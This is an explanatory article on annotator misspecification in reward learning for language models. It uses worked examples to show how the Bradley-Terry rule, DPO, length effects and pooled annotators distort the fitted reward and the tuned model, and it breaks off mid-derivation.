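# Annotator misspecification: what happens when a reward model assumes the wrong thing about its raters

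## Learning a reward from pairwise judgments

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgments of their outputs. An annotator, either a person or sometimes another model used in place of one, reads two answers to the same prompt and says which is better. Developers collect thousands of these judgments and use them to fit a reward model, a function that gives every answer a single score. They then tune the language model to produce answers with high scores.

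Fitting a reward to pairwise judgments requires an annotator model, a rule that connects the scores of two answers to how often an annotator picks each one. For example, it gives the probability that an annotator prefers an answer that scores 2 to one that scores 1. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952, but real annotators may not choose that way. Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, named an unintended mismatch between the rule and the real choices "annotator misspecification" and found that it can lead to badly tuned models. The mismatch distorts the reward when developers fit it, and the language model is then tuned on that reward.

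### Collecting the judgments

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual pipeline. Developers start with a language model that has already learned to follow instructions by imitating good example answers. They give it a prompt, sample two answers, and show both to an annotator. They then keep the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected one.

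*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, includes one such record from a dataset called PRISM. The prompt asks who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, as of its last update, and advised checking a recent source. The annotator preferred the second answer, perhaps because of the name, the caution or the fuller reply. The prompt and the two ranked answers don't show which.

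The amount of data varies a good deal. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the reward data for InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, covered 33,000 prompts. Annotators ranked four to nine answers per prompt, so each prompt produced 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons. Tülu 3, a later open recipe, used about a million preference pairs.

Such a dataset depends on the pair distribution $q$, from which developers draw the pairs to compare, and on the probability that an annotator picks one side of a given pair. Developers control $q$ but can only guess at that probability.

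### The formula and the loss

Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_A$ and $y_B$ for the two answers, and $r(x,y)$ for the reward of an answer. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an annotator prefers A to B with probability

$$P(y_A \succ y_B \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_A)}}{e^{r(x,y_A)}+e^{r(x,y_B)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_A)-r(x,y_B)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The link function $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns a difference in reward into a probability of choice. When two answers have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. An answer whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance, and one whose reward is higher by 3 has a 95% chance.

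The reward model itself is usually a copy of the language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. Developers adjust its parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the cross-entropy loss

$$\mathcal{L}(r)=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

where $y_w$ is the answer that won and $y_l$ the one that lost. If the reward model gave the actual winner a 90% chance, that judgment adds 0.11 to the loss before averaging. At 50% it adds 0.69, and at 10% it adds 2.30. Liu and colleagues point out that with a linear reward on fixed features of the text this is ordinary logistic regression, run on the difference between the two answers' features.

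The loss depends only on differences between rewards, so adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt doesn't change it. The data therefore determine the rewards only up to a constant for each prompt. Rafailov and colleagues prove that this constant doesn't affect the tuned model either.

### Three answers, worked through

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, and that the annotator carries in mind a preference of 0.6 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.1 for C. Dumoulin and colleagues call this an implicit preference distribution: a probability distribution over outputs that the annotator is assumed to consult when choosing. Faced with two answers, the annotator picks each in proportion to its share:

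$$P(A\succ B)=\tfrac{0.6}{0.9}=0.667,\qquad P(A\succ C)=\tfrac{0.6}{0.7}=0.857,\qquad P(B\succ C)=\tfrac{0.3}{0.4}=0.75.$$

The reward model starts with no knowledge of the shares and has only the choices to go on. For a pair in which one side wins with probability $p$, the slope of the expected loss with respect to the reward difference $d$ is $\sigma(d)-p$. The loss is therefore lowest where $\sigma(d)=p$, which means $d=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. The three pairs give

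$$r_A-r_B=\log 2=0.693,\qquad r_A-r_C=\log 6=1.792,\qquad r_B-r_C=\log 3=1.099.$$

With $r_C$ set to zero, the fitted rewards are 1.792, 1.099 and 0. They equal the logarithms of the true shares (−0.511, −1.204 and −2.303) plus 2.303. Exponentiating the rewards gives 6, 3 and 1, and dividing these by their sum gives back the true shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

Three rewards have only two free differences between them, so any two of the choice probabilities in this calculation determine what the third must be. The three probabilities are consistent here (0.693 plus 1.099 is 1.792) because the imagined annotator follows the formula. If the same annotator had picked A over C only 60% of the time, no set of rewards would reproduce all three probabilities, and the fit would be a compromise that depends on how often each pair came up.

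Dumoulin and colleagues prove that, in general, if annotators follow the formula and every pair has some chance of being drawn, the loss reaches its minimum when $e^{r}$ is proportional to the implicit preference distribution. In a simulation, they also trained a small neural network as the reward model on 32,768 randomly drawn pairs, using a two-humped preference distribution on the interval from −10 to 10. The network recovered both humps. The simulated annotator followed the formula by construction, so the result confirms the algebra but is not evidence about real annotators. Whether real annotators follow the formula is, they write, "essentially an empirical question".

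### Tuning the language model

With a reward in hand, developers tune the language model to raise it. They do not let the model chase the reward freely. The reward model is reliable only for text like the text it was trained on, and a language model that strays far from there may find answers that score well and are bad. So the objective includes a penalty for distance from the starting model:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big),\qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

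Here $\pi$ is the language model in training, treated as a probability distribution over answers, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model before tuning. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as $\pi$ puts more probability on answers that are unlikely under $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

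This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why, divide the objective by $-\beta$ and rearrange. What remains to be minimised, for each prompt, is $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)-\log Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on $\pi$, and the first is smallest, at zero, when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. In practice reinforcement learning only approximates this optimum.

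The size of $\beta$ matters more than one might expect. Suppose the starting model gives each of the three answers a probability of one third.

| Answer | Implicit preference | Fitted reward | Tuned, β = 1 | Tuned, β = 0.5 | Tuned, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 1.792 | 0.600 | 0.783 | 0.999 |
| B | 0.3 | 1.099 | 0.300 | 0.196 | 0.001 |
| C | 0.1 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.022 | below 0.001 |

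The tuned model reproduces the annotator's preferences only at $\beta=1$. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 as their default and 0.5 for summarisation, and at 0.1 a two-to-one preference for A over B turns into near certainty. Errors grow in the same way, so at $\beta=0.1$ a mistake of 0.5 in a reward difference multiplies the odds between two answers by $e^{5}$, or about 148. A wrong annotator model that causes a small error in the reward can therefore cause a large one in the language model.

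### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the judgments without fitting a separate reward model. Its derivation takes three lines. Solve the closed form above for the reward, put the result into the Bradley-Terry formula, where $Z(x)$ cancels because both answers share a prompt, and replace the unknown optimum with the model in training:

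$$\begin{aligned}
r(x,y)&=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)\\[4pt]
P(y_A\succ y_B\mid x)&=\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_A\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_A\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_B\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_B\mid x)}\right)\\[4pt]
\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi)&=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]
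\end{aligned}$$

In the table, the tuned odds of A against B at $\beta=0.5$ are 4 to 1. Half the natural logarithm of 4 is 0.693, which matches the learned reward difference between A and B.

DPO has no reward model, but it still relies on the assumptions behind one. The second line is the Bradley-Terry formula in other symbols, and Rafailov and colleagues describe their method as equivalent to fitting a reparametrised Bradley-Terry model. If annotators choose by some other rule, DPO is misspecified too.

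### Where the formula came from, and who still uses it

Ralph Bradley and M. E. Terry published their paper on "the method of paired comparisons" in *Biometrika* in 1952 (Encyclopedia of Mathematics, *Bradley Terry model*). In a later review, *Paired Comparisons*, Bradley names food technology, marketing research and sport as the method's most notable fields of application. The psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived the same expression in 1959 from the axiom that the odds of picking one option over another do not change when other options are added or removed. The expression is therefore also called the Luce choice rule.

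Other arguments also lead to the Bradley–Terry model. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023) reviews the more notable ones and proves that, under plausible constraints and by an explicit measure of simplicity, it is the simplest model for the task. That is a decent reason to try the model first, but it isn't evidence about how people compare two chatbot answers.

The formula remains the default. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) uses the same closed form and substitution, and Lambert, in an edition dated September 2026, still calls the Bradley-Terry reward model the most common kind. Meta added a margin to the loss for strongly preferred answers in Llama 2, but the Llama 3 team dropped it after seeing diminishing gains. Developers now use language models prompted as judges for some of the work, though Lambert finds that these tend to score lower than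 conventional reward models on tests made for reward models.

A smaller share of training now depends on preferences. Much reinforcement learning uses verifiable rewards, where a program can check a mathematical answer or run a piece of code. The published recipe for DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, introduces preference-based reward models in the last stage, alongside further training on reasoning problems. It is hard to know how developers of the leading closed models divide training between the two kinds of reward, since they have not released full details.

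### What the formula takes for granted

The formula is short because it leaves things out. Five assumptions stand behind it.

1. All annotators share one scale. The reward $r(x,y)$ carries no label for the person judging, so if people want different things, the fitted number is a blend that may describe none of them.
2. The link is logistic. If reward differences turn into choices along some other curve, the fitted differences can have the wrong size even where their order is right.
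3. Every judgment is equally reliable. Where some annotators slip more often than others, or some prompts are harder to judge, careless choices count for as much as careful ones.
4. Annotators judge the quality of the output as such. Should they respond to length or a confident tone instead, the reward will measure length or confidence.
5. No unrecorded fact affects the choice. When something outside the record does sway annotators, the reward model can only treat its effect as chance.

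Randomness in judgments is not a problem in itself, because the formula already gives the weaker answer some probability of winning. But Liu and colleagues, who present the model as a standard choice, also describe human feedback as "inherently noisy, subjective, and heterogeneous across annotators", and the formula does not account for differences between annotators.

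## What makes an annotator model wrong

Annotator misspecification is an unwanted mismatch between the annotator model assumed in training and the process that produced the judgments. The idea comes from statistics, where Geyer (2003), in *5601 Notes*, calls a model, written as a family $f_\theta$, misspecified when no value of $\theta$ makes $f_\theta$ match the true distribution of the data, $g$.

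Annotator misspecification is broader than misspecification as Geyer defines it. Under Geyer's definition, a reward model that reproduces every choice probability exactly isn't misspecified, but Dumoulin and colleagues show that a language model tuned on those same choices can miss what the annotator prefers. Developers can't tell from the choices alone what rule turned preferences into choices, so they have to assume one.

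### What a fitted reward estimates

Theorem 1 of Dumoulin and colleagues is the earlier result that, under the Luce choice rule, the fitted reward recovers the implicit preference distribution $p^*$. The proof takes a few steps. Leave out the prompt to keep the symbols short. Apart from a term that doesn't depend on $r$, the cross-entropy loss equals

$$\mathbb{E}_{(A,B)\sim q}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P^*(A\succ B)\,\big\|\,\sigma(r(A)-r(B))\big)\Big],$$

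where $P^*(A\succ B)$ is the annotator's true probability of picking A and $q$ is the pair distribution. This is lowest when the two probabilities agree for every pair. Under the Luce rule the true probability is $\sigma(\log p^*(A)-\log p^*(B))$. Since $\sigma$ always increases, equal probabilities require equal differences:

$$r(A)-\log p^*(A)=r(B)-\log p^*(B)\quad\text{for every pair.}$$

If we hold A fixed and vary B over all the other outputs, the right-hand side must stay the same, so $r=\log p^*+C$ for some constant $C$, and $e^{r}$ is proportional to $p^*$.

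On this reading, a reward model estimates a probability distribution, so developers could skip the separate reward model, set $r=\log\pi$, and fit the language model $\pi$ directly to the judgments. Probabilities must sum to one, which fixes the additive constant in $r$, and the best fit is $\pi=p^*$.

Mikkola, Acerbi and Klami (2025) take the idea further in *Score-Based Density Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*. They start from the distribution of winning options and prove that at each point its log-density slopes in the same direction as that of the distribution they want to estimate. They then correct for the difference in steepness. With a diffusion model, they recovered complicated distributions from hundreds to thousands of comparisons. But their experts were simulated and their estimator assumes the Bradley-Terry model, so the result isn't evidence about how people choose.

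### The wider family of rules

Dumoulin and colleagues extend the theorem to rules that give each output a score

$$\Omega_p(x)=f(x)\log p(x)+g(x),\qquad f(x)>0,$$

with the annotator picking A over B with probability $\sigma(\Omega_p(A)-\Omega_p(B))$. The factor $f$ stretches or shrinks the log-preference, possibly by a different amount for each output. The term $g$ adds a bonus or a penalty that has nothing to do with the preference. The Luce rule has $f=1$ and $g=0$. Every member of the family keeps the logistic link and a single score per output, so an annotator who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A falls outside all of them.

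Theorem 2 covers the case where the annotator and the language model share the same $f$ and $g$. The loss is then lowest when $\pi=p^*$. The argument about equal differences applies to the scores, which can differ only by a constant:

$$f(x)\log p^*(x)+g(x)=f(x)\log\pi(x)+g(x)+C\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p^*(x)=\pi(x)\,e^{C/f(x)}.$$

Both distributions sum to one, so the average of $e^{C/f(x)}$ under $\pi$ must be 1. Because $f$ is positive, every factor would be greater than 1 if $C$ were positive and less than 1 if $C$ were negative. So $C$ is zero and the two distributions are the same.

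Now suppose the annotator follows $f_a$ and $g_a$ while the developers assume $f_m$ and $g_m$. Setting the scores equal up to a constant gives

$$\log\pi(x)=\frac{f_a(x)\log p^*(x)+g_a(x)-g_m(x)+C}{f_m(x)}.$$

For a finite set of outputs, exactly one value of $C$ makes these probabilities sum to one. A language model that can represent any distribution can therefore fit the choices perfectly under any $f_m$ and $g_m$ in the family, but the distribution it learns is different for each. More judgments on the same pairs won't show which distribution is right.

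### One dataset, two readings

DPO belongs to this family. Its formula for the choice probability corresponds to $f=\beta$ and $g=-\beta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model.

Take a prompt with two answers. The starting model gives A a probability of 0.2 and B a probability of 0.8, and annotators pick A 80% of the time. With $\beta=1$, DPO looks for the distribution that satisfies

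$$\log\frac{\pi(A)}{0.2}-\log\frac{\pi(B)}{0.8}=\log\frac{0.8}{0.2}=\log 4,$$

which gives $\pi(A)/\pi(B)=4\times 0.25=1$. The tuned model produces each answer half the time.

DPO is correct if annotators judge improvement over the starting model. For example, an annotator's implicit preference might be 0.5 for each answer, while the starting model gives A a probability of 0.2 and B a probability of 0.8. Matching that preference would make A 2.5 times as likely and B 0.625 times as likely. The ratio of those numbers is 4 to 1, so the annotator picks A 80% of the time, and DPO recovers the preference exactly.

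This annotator model is wrong if annotators follow the Luce rule. If they choose A over B 80% of the time, their preference is then 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B, but the tuned model gives B more than twice the share it should. The judgments and the training loss are the same whether or not the annotator model is right.

Dumoulin and colleagues suggest that the improvement reading could hold if annotators correct for the basic fluency of the outputs. Taken literally, this reading requires annotators to know how probable the starting model made each answer, which they usually don't. But the Luce reading also makes a strong assumption. It treats the share of times an annotator picks an answer as the share of outputs the annotator would like to see, though someone who picks A 80% of the time may want A every time.

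For a Luce annotator the general result follows from the same step as before. Set $\log p^*$ equal to DPO's score plus a constant and solve for $\pi$:

$$\log p^*(x)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)}+C\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \pi(x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\,p^*(x)^{1/\beta}.$$

The tuned model's probabilities are the starting model's probabilities times the annotator's preference, with $\beta$ setting how sharply the preference counts. In the example, $\beta=0.5$ gives 0.8 and 0.2, which matches the Luce annotator by coincidence. At $\beta=0.1$, the default in the original DPO paper, B's probability is about four in a million.

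Dumoulin and colleagues checked the formula on a simulated Luce annotator whose preference distribution had two peaks. They started from a broad model with one peak and ran DPO with $\beta$ at 1, 4 and 16. Each time, the tuned distribution followed the product the formula predicted.

### When the mismatch is deliberate

A developer may want the tuned model to be the product of the starting model's probabilities and a term based on the reward, because the starting model has learned to write fluent text and annotators have compared only some of its answers. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) formalizes this by treating the starting model as a prior belief about good text, the reward as evidence, and the tuned model as the updated belief. A developer with this aim deliberately chooses a model rule that differs from the annotator's.

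Dumoulin and colleagues also design a mismatch to order. With $f=1/\alpha$ and $g=(1-1/\alpha)\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, training on a Luce annotator's choices leads to

$$\pi(x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)^{1-\alpha}\,p^*(x)^{\alpha}.$$

Here the result stays close to the starting model when $\alpha$ is near 0 and equals the annotator's preference when $\alpha$ is 1. In the two-answer example, $\alpha=0.75$ gives A two thirds of the probability. DPO's product has no equivalent parameter because it always includes the starting model at full weight.

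*Beyond RLHF* (2025) aims instead to recover an assumed ideal language model $\pi^*$, so it treats the same product as a defect. It assumes that annotators pick each answer in proportion to $\pi^*(x)^\gamma$, with $\gamma$ usually between 0 and 1. That is the family above with $f=\gamma$ and $g=0$. Tuning with a KL penalty then leads to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\cdot(\pi^*)^{\gamma/\beta}$. If $\beta$ is fixed, the result still depends on the starting model, however many judgments developers collect. If they shrink $\beta$ towards zero, the model ends up always giving the top answer. In a simulation under this assumption, ordinary RLHF failed to converge to the ideal model even with $\beta$ tuned separately for each amount of data. A version with an extra entropy term, which rewards the model for spreading its probability, did converge. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models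 with RLHF* (2024) also treats the KL penalty as a source of bias and calls the extreme case preference collapse.

So the word "unwanted" in the definition matters. If two developers use the same equation, one to produce a fluent compromise and the other to match annotators' preferences, only the second has a misspecified annotator model. An outsider can't tell whether the model is misspecified without knowing what the developers meant to build.

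### Why sentence length causes trouble

The Luce rule gives strange results when the outputs are text and $p^*$ is a language model's distribution. A language model computes a sentence's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each extra token multiplies the product by a number below 1, so long sentences get tiny probabilities even when every word is a good choice.

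Suppose a 10-token sentence has a probability of 0.1 per token and a 40-token sentence has 0.2 per token. The long sentence is better per token, but its total probability is about $10^{-28}$, compared with $10^{-10}$ for the short one, so an annotator following the Luce rule would almost never choose it.

Dumoulin and colleagues propose a length-normalised rule, which takes the average log-probability per token instead of the sum:

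$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{p^*(A)^{1/|A|}}{p^*(A)^{1/|A|}+p^*(B)^{1/|B|}}.$$

Here $|A|$ is the number of tokens in A. This is the member of the family with $f(x)=1/|x|$ and $g=0$. In the example, the annotator now picks the long sentence with probability $0.2/(0.2+0.1)$, or 67%.

An experiment tested how much the choice of rule matters, using three small language models trained on a standard collection of sentences: one on sentences of every length below 50 tokens, one on those up to 20 tokens, and one on those of 30 to 50. Each model served as the implicit preference distribution of a synthetic annotator. The annotators compared sentences from the all-lengths model, sorted into short (up to 20 tokens), medium (21 to 29) and long (30 or more). The table gives the average probability of preferring the shorter sentence under the plain Luce rule and under the length-normalised one.

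| Annotator's training sentences | Short over medium | Short over long | Medium over long |
|---|---|---|---|
| All lengths | 91% / 40% | 99% / 36% | 92% / 46% |
| Short only | 99% / 95% | 100% / 100% | 99% / 98% |
| Long only | 92% / 25% | 97% / 5% | 79% / 16% |

The bottom row shows the effect of $f$ most clearly. A model that has learned only from long sentences will produce long sentences. Under the plain rule, an annotator with that same distribution prefers a short sentence to a long one 97% of the time, compared with 5% under the length-normalised rule. Only $f$ differs between the two columns, so changing it is enough to reverse the preference.

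The opposite mistake also causes problems. If annotators follow the length-normalised rule and developers fit a language model under the plain one, the exact optimum is $\pi(x)\propto p^*(x)^{1/|x|}$. This distribution hardly penalises long strings, and with a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, each extra position multiplies the number of possible strings by 30,000. Nearly all the probability would therefore fall on strings of the maximum length, most of them nonsense. Practical training starts from a fluent model and sees very few of the possible pairs, so it shouldn't get anywhere near this optimum.

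Dumoulin and colleagues call the length-normalised rule more realistic and note that real feedback datasets lean slightly towards longer answers. That counts against reading $p^*$ under the plain rule as a distribution one could sample text from, but not against using the Bradley-Terry formula to describe choices, since a reward model can assign any score to a long answer.

### What a wrong model converges to

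So far, some set of rewards has always fit the choices perfectly, but often none will. The earlier three-answer annotator, for example, picks A over C only 60% of the time, so no set of rewards fits all three pairs.

Statisticians worked out long ago what happens then. Halbert White's "Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models", in Econometrica (1982), is a standard reference. As *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (2017) states the result, which it credits to Huber and White, the estimate converges under suitable conditions to the member of the assumed family with the smallest KL divergence from the true distribution. For pairwise judgments that means

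$$r^\dagger=\arg\min_r\;\mathbb{E}_{(A,B)\sim q}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P^*(A\succ B)\,\big\|\,\sigma(r(A)-r(B))\big)\Big].$$

When the annotator model is wrong, the learned reward function depends on the pair distribution $q$. No reward function can fit every pair, and the weight $q$ gives each pair determines which ones fit badly. If the model were right, one reward function would bring the divergence to zero for every pair at once, and the weights would make no difference.

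The table shows the calculation for the inconsistent annotator on two datasets. In one, the three pairs are equally common. In the other, the pair of A and B makes up 10% of the comparisons, and each of the two pairs involving C makes up 45%.

| | A over B | B over C | A over C | Rewards of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator's true choices | 67% | 75% | 60% | none fit |
| Fit, equal shares | 56% | 65% | 70% | 0.86, 0.61, 0 |
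| Fit, A and B rarely meet | 44% | 70% | 65% | 0.62, 0.85, 0 |

In the second dataset, B ranks above A, although the annotator behaves the same way as in the first and prefers A in two out of three direct comparisons. Tuning makes the disagreement between the two rewards larger. With $\beta=0.1$ and a starting model that gives A and B equal probability, the first reward makes A about 13 times as likely as B, and the second makes B about 10 times as likely as A.

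Cyclic preferences are an even worse problem, and *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) says they arise when different attributes dominate different comparisons. A person might pick A over B for accuracy, B over C for tone and C over A for brevity. If they make each of these choices 70% of the time and the pairs are equally common, the closest fit gives all three answers the same reward and predicts a 50% split on every pair.

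There are other ways to define "closest". *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) converts the choice probabilities to log-odds and finds the rewards with the smallest squared error, weighting all pairs equally. For the annotator in the table this gives 0.87, 0.64 and 0, close to the fit with equal shares. The result no longer depends on how often each pair appeared, but the method needs a decent estimate of every choice probability, which nobody has for free text.

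*The Statistical Compass* (2026) describes the closest fit as the procedure's actual target, and warns that this can be dangerous if the quantity of interest was something else. The problem can't be detected from the optimisation, which converges to $r^\dagger$ as smoothly as it would to a true reward. The usual formula for the estimate's uncertainty also stops being valid, and Geyer derives its replacement, the sandwich estimator.

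### Failures with other causes

A reward model can be wrong for reasons that have nothing to do with the annotator model, and the remedies are different.

The Bradley-Terry model allows for random noise in the labels, but it is wrong when the labels vary in a pattern that its formula leaves out. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers the possibility that a rater's state shifts during a session and systematically distorts the labels. This drift would look like noise in a single record, but averaging over more records made under the same conditions wouldn't remove it.

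Errors from having too little data shrink as more data come in. After 100 judgments on one pair, the estimate of a true 80% preference has a standard error of 4 percentage points, and after 10,000 the standard error is 0.4 points. The 30-point gap in the DPO example does not shrink with more data.

With limited data, a simple but wrong model can be the better choice. In *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, Tang, Wang and Jin (2025) tested the Bradley-Terry model on eight datasets of wins and losses, including human votes between chatbots, and rejected it on all eight. They then compared Elo ratings, which fit the Bradley-Terry formula one game at a time, with more flexible methods. For the board game Renju, with about 50 games per player, Elo predicted the next result better than a method that tracks each pair separately (a loss of 0.604 against 0.669). For Hearthstone, with 27 competitors and about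 4,600 games each, the pair-by-pair method did slightly better (0.685 against 0.690). On the chatbot votes, all the methods scored within 0.002 of each other, so the rejection there is a poor guide to how much the formula hurts prediction. These results also concern ratings of whole chatbots, and predicting votes between individual answers is harder.

A model may also be too small to represent the correct reward. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, assume unlimited data from annotators who follow the Bradley-Terry model perfectly. They prove that DPO then finds the closest reward the language model can represent, measured by KL divergence weighted by how often each pair appears. This is the same closest-fit formula, but the restriction is now on the language model.

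Gopalan and colleagues give an example with three answers, whose true rewards are 1, 2 and 0. The language model has one adjustable parameter, $\theta$, and gives the answers probabilities in the ratio $e^{\theta}:e^{-\theta}:1$, so raising the first answer's probability always lowers the second's. If nearly all comparisons are between the first and third answers, DPO sets $\theta$ to get that pair right. At $\beta=10$ this gives $\theta\approx0.1$ and probabilities of 0.367, 0.301 and 0.332. The best answer becomes the least likely, and the average reward falls from 1 to 0.97. If all pairs are compared equally often, $\theta$ moves the other way and the average reward rises. They call this misspecification too, and in the statistical sense it is, but better assumptions about annotators wouldn't help. Their remedy adds auxiliary variables to the DPO loss.

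Even when the annotator model is correct, the data may lack the comparisons needed to determine some rewards. If annotators compare A with B and C with D, but never compare A or B with C or D, adding the same constant to the rewards of C and D doesn't change the predictions for these comparisons. An answer that has won all its comparisons has no finite best-fitting reward, since a higher one always fits slightly better. Bong and Rinaldo (2021), in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*, study when a Bradley-Terry fit exists, which depends on which items were compared and how lopsided the results were.

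Over-optimisation comes later, when tuning leads the language model to outputs that the reward model scores too highly. The KL penalty is meant to prevent this but may do less than hoped. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) relays a finding that the penalty raised the proxy reward at the same distance from the starting model, with no gain in true reward. Over-optimisation can spoil a reward even when the annotator model is correct, because any reward fitted to limited data has errors. It grows with the amount of optimisation, so stopping early helps, whereas a misspecified annotator model sets the wrong target from the first step.

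### A hard case

These causes can occur together. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) studies several annotators who each follow the Bradley-Terry model with their own rewards. Developers pool the judgments and fit one reward function, which takes each answer only as an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the text. Because each annotator follows Bradley-Terry, it isn't obvious that the annotator model is wrong.

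Suppose two annotators each supply half the judgments. The first has rewards of 4, 2 and 0 for answers A, B and C. The second doesn't disagree with the first, but has no preference and flips a coin.

| | A over B | B over C | A over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator | 88% | 88% | 98% |
| Second annotator | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Pooled | 69% | 69% | 74% |

In log-odds, the pooled figures are 0.80, 0.80 and 1.05. Under a single reward, the third would equal the sum of the other two, 1.60. Even a reward model that can give each answer any score can't fit these choices, so the annotator model is wrong about the pool, although it describes each annotator correctly. Recording who made each judgment and fitting a separate reward for each annotator would remove the problem.

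If the embedding gives B and C identical numbers, the reward model must score them equally and predict 50% for that pair, whoever is judging. A richer embedding helps with this, but annotator labels don't. Errors from the embedding and the annotator model add up in one training loss, but changing one part at a time separates them.

Without C, the example would have no misfit, because a reward difference of 0.80 between A and B reproduces the pooled 69% exactly. But 0.80 still isn't either annotator's reward difference, which is 2 for one and 0 for the other.

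## Two annotators treated as one

Pooling judgments does the most damage when annotators want opposite things. Dumoulin and colleagues show this in two experiments, one on coffee and one on sentence length. Both use simulated annotators, so the experimenters know exactly what each annotator likes and can compare that with the tuned model's output.

### Iced coffee and hot coffee

One annotator likes iced coffee and the other likes hot coffee. In each round, a randomly chosen annotator tastes two coffees at random temperatures and says which is better. The dataset records the temperatures and the choice, but not who made it.

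Temperature is a number between −10 and 10. The iced-coffee drinker's implicit preference distribution has a narrow peak at −2.5 (standard deviation 0.25), and the hot-coffee drinker's has a broader peak at 2.5 (standard deviation 1). The iced-coffee drinker makes two fifths of the judgments. In the team's earlier simulation, a single annotator had these two peaks in the same proportions, and the reward model recovered both.

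Two people make the choices here, but the training still assumes one. The tuned model serves coffee at temperatures between the two annotators' favorites, and neither of them enjoys it.

With these two distributions, an in-between coffee can beat both annotators' favourites. When a coffee at 1.0 is compared with the hot-coffee drinker's favourite at 2.5, that drinker picks the favourite about three quarters of the time. The iced-coffee drinker likes neither but picks 1.0 practically every time because it is closer to iced. Overall, 1.0 wins about 55% of these comparisons. It wins 60% against the iced-coffee drinker's favourite at −2.5, because the hot-coffee drinker always picks 1.0. Yet the hot-coffee drinker likes the coffee at 1.0 only a third as much as the one at 2.5, and the iced-coffee drinker hardly likes it at all.

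Over large parts of the temperature range, the pooled choices split almost evenly because the two annotators have strong preferences in opposite directions. Dumoulin and colleagues plot these choice probabilities next to those of the fitted model, which doesn't reproduce them.

### Averaging choices and averaging tastes

A smaller example with three temperatures makes the calculation easier to follow. Annotator 1 has preferences of 0.90 for cold, 0.09 for lukewarm and 0.01 for hot. Annotator 2 has preferences of 0.01 for cold, 0.09 for lukewarm and 0.90 for hot. Each follows the Luce choice rule and makes half the judgments.

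| | Cold over lukewarm | Lukewarm over hot | Cold over hot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | 90.9% | 90.0% | 98.9% |
| Annotator 2 | 10.0% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| Pooled judgments | 50.5% | 49.5% | 50.0% |
| One annotator with the averaged tastes | 83.5% | 16.5% | 50.0% |

The last row describes an imaginary person who has the average of the two annotators' preferences, which is 0.455 for cold, 0.09 for lukewarm and 0.455 for hot. This person likes both extremes and picks cold over lukewarm 83% of the time, but in the pooled judgments cold beats lukewarm only 50.5% of the time.

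The two rows differ because they give the annotators different weights. Let $w_i$ be annotator $i$'s share of the judgments, $p_i$ that annotator's preference distribution, and $P_i(A\succ B)$ the probability that the annotator picks A over B. Pooling gives

$$P_{\text{pool}}(A\succ B)=\sum_i w_i\,P_i(A\succ B).$$

For one annotator with averaged tastes, the Luce rule can be rearranged into

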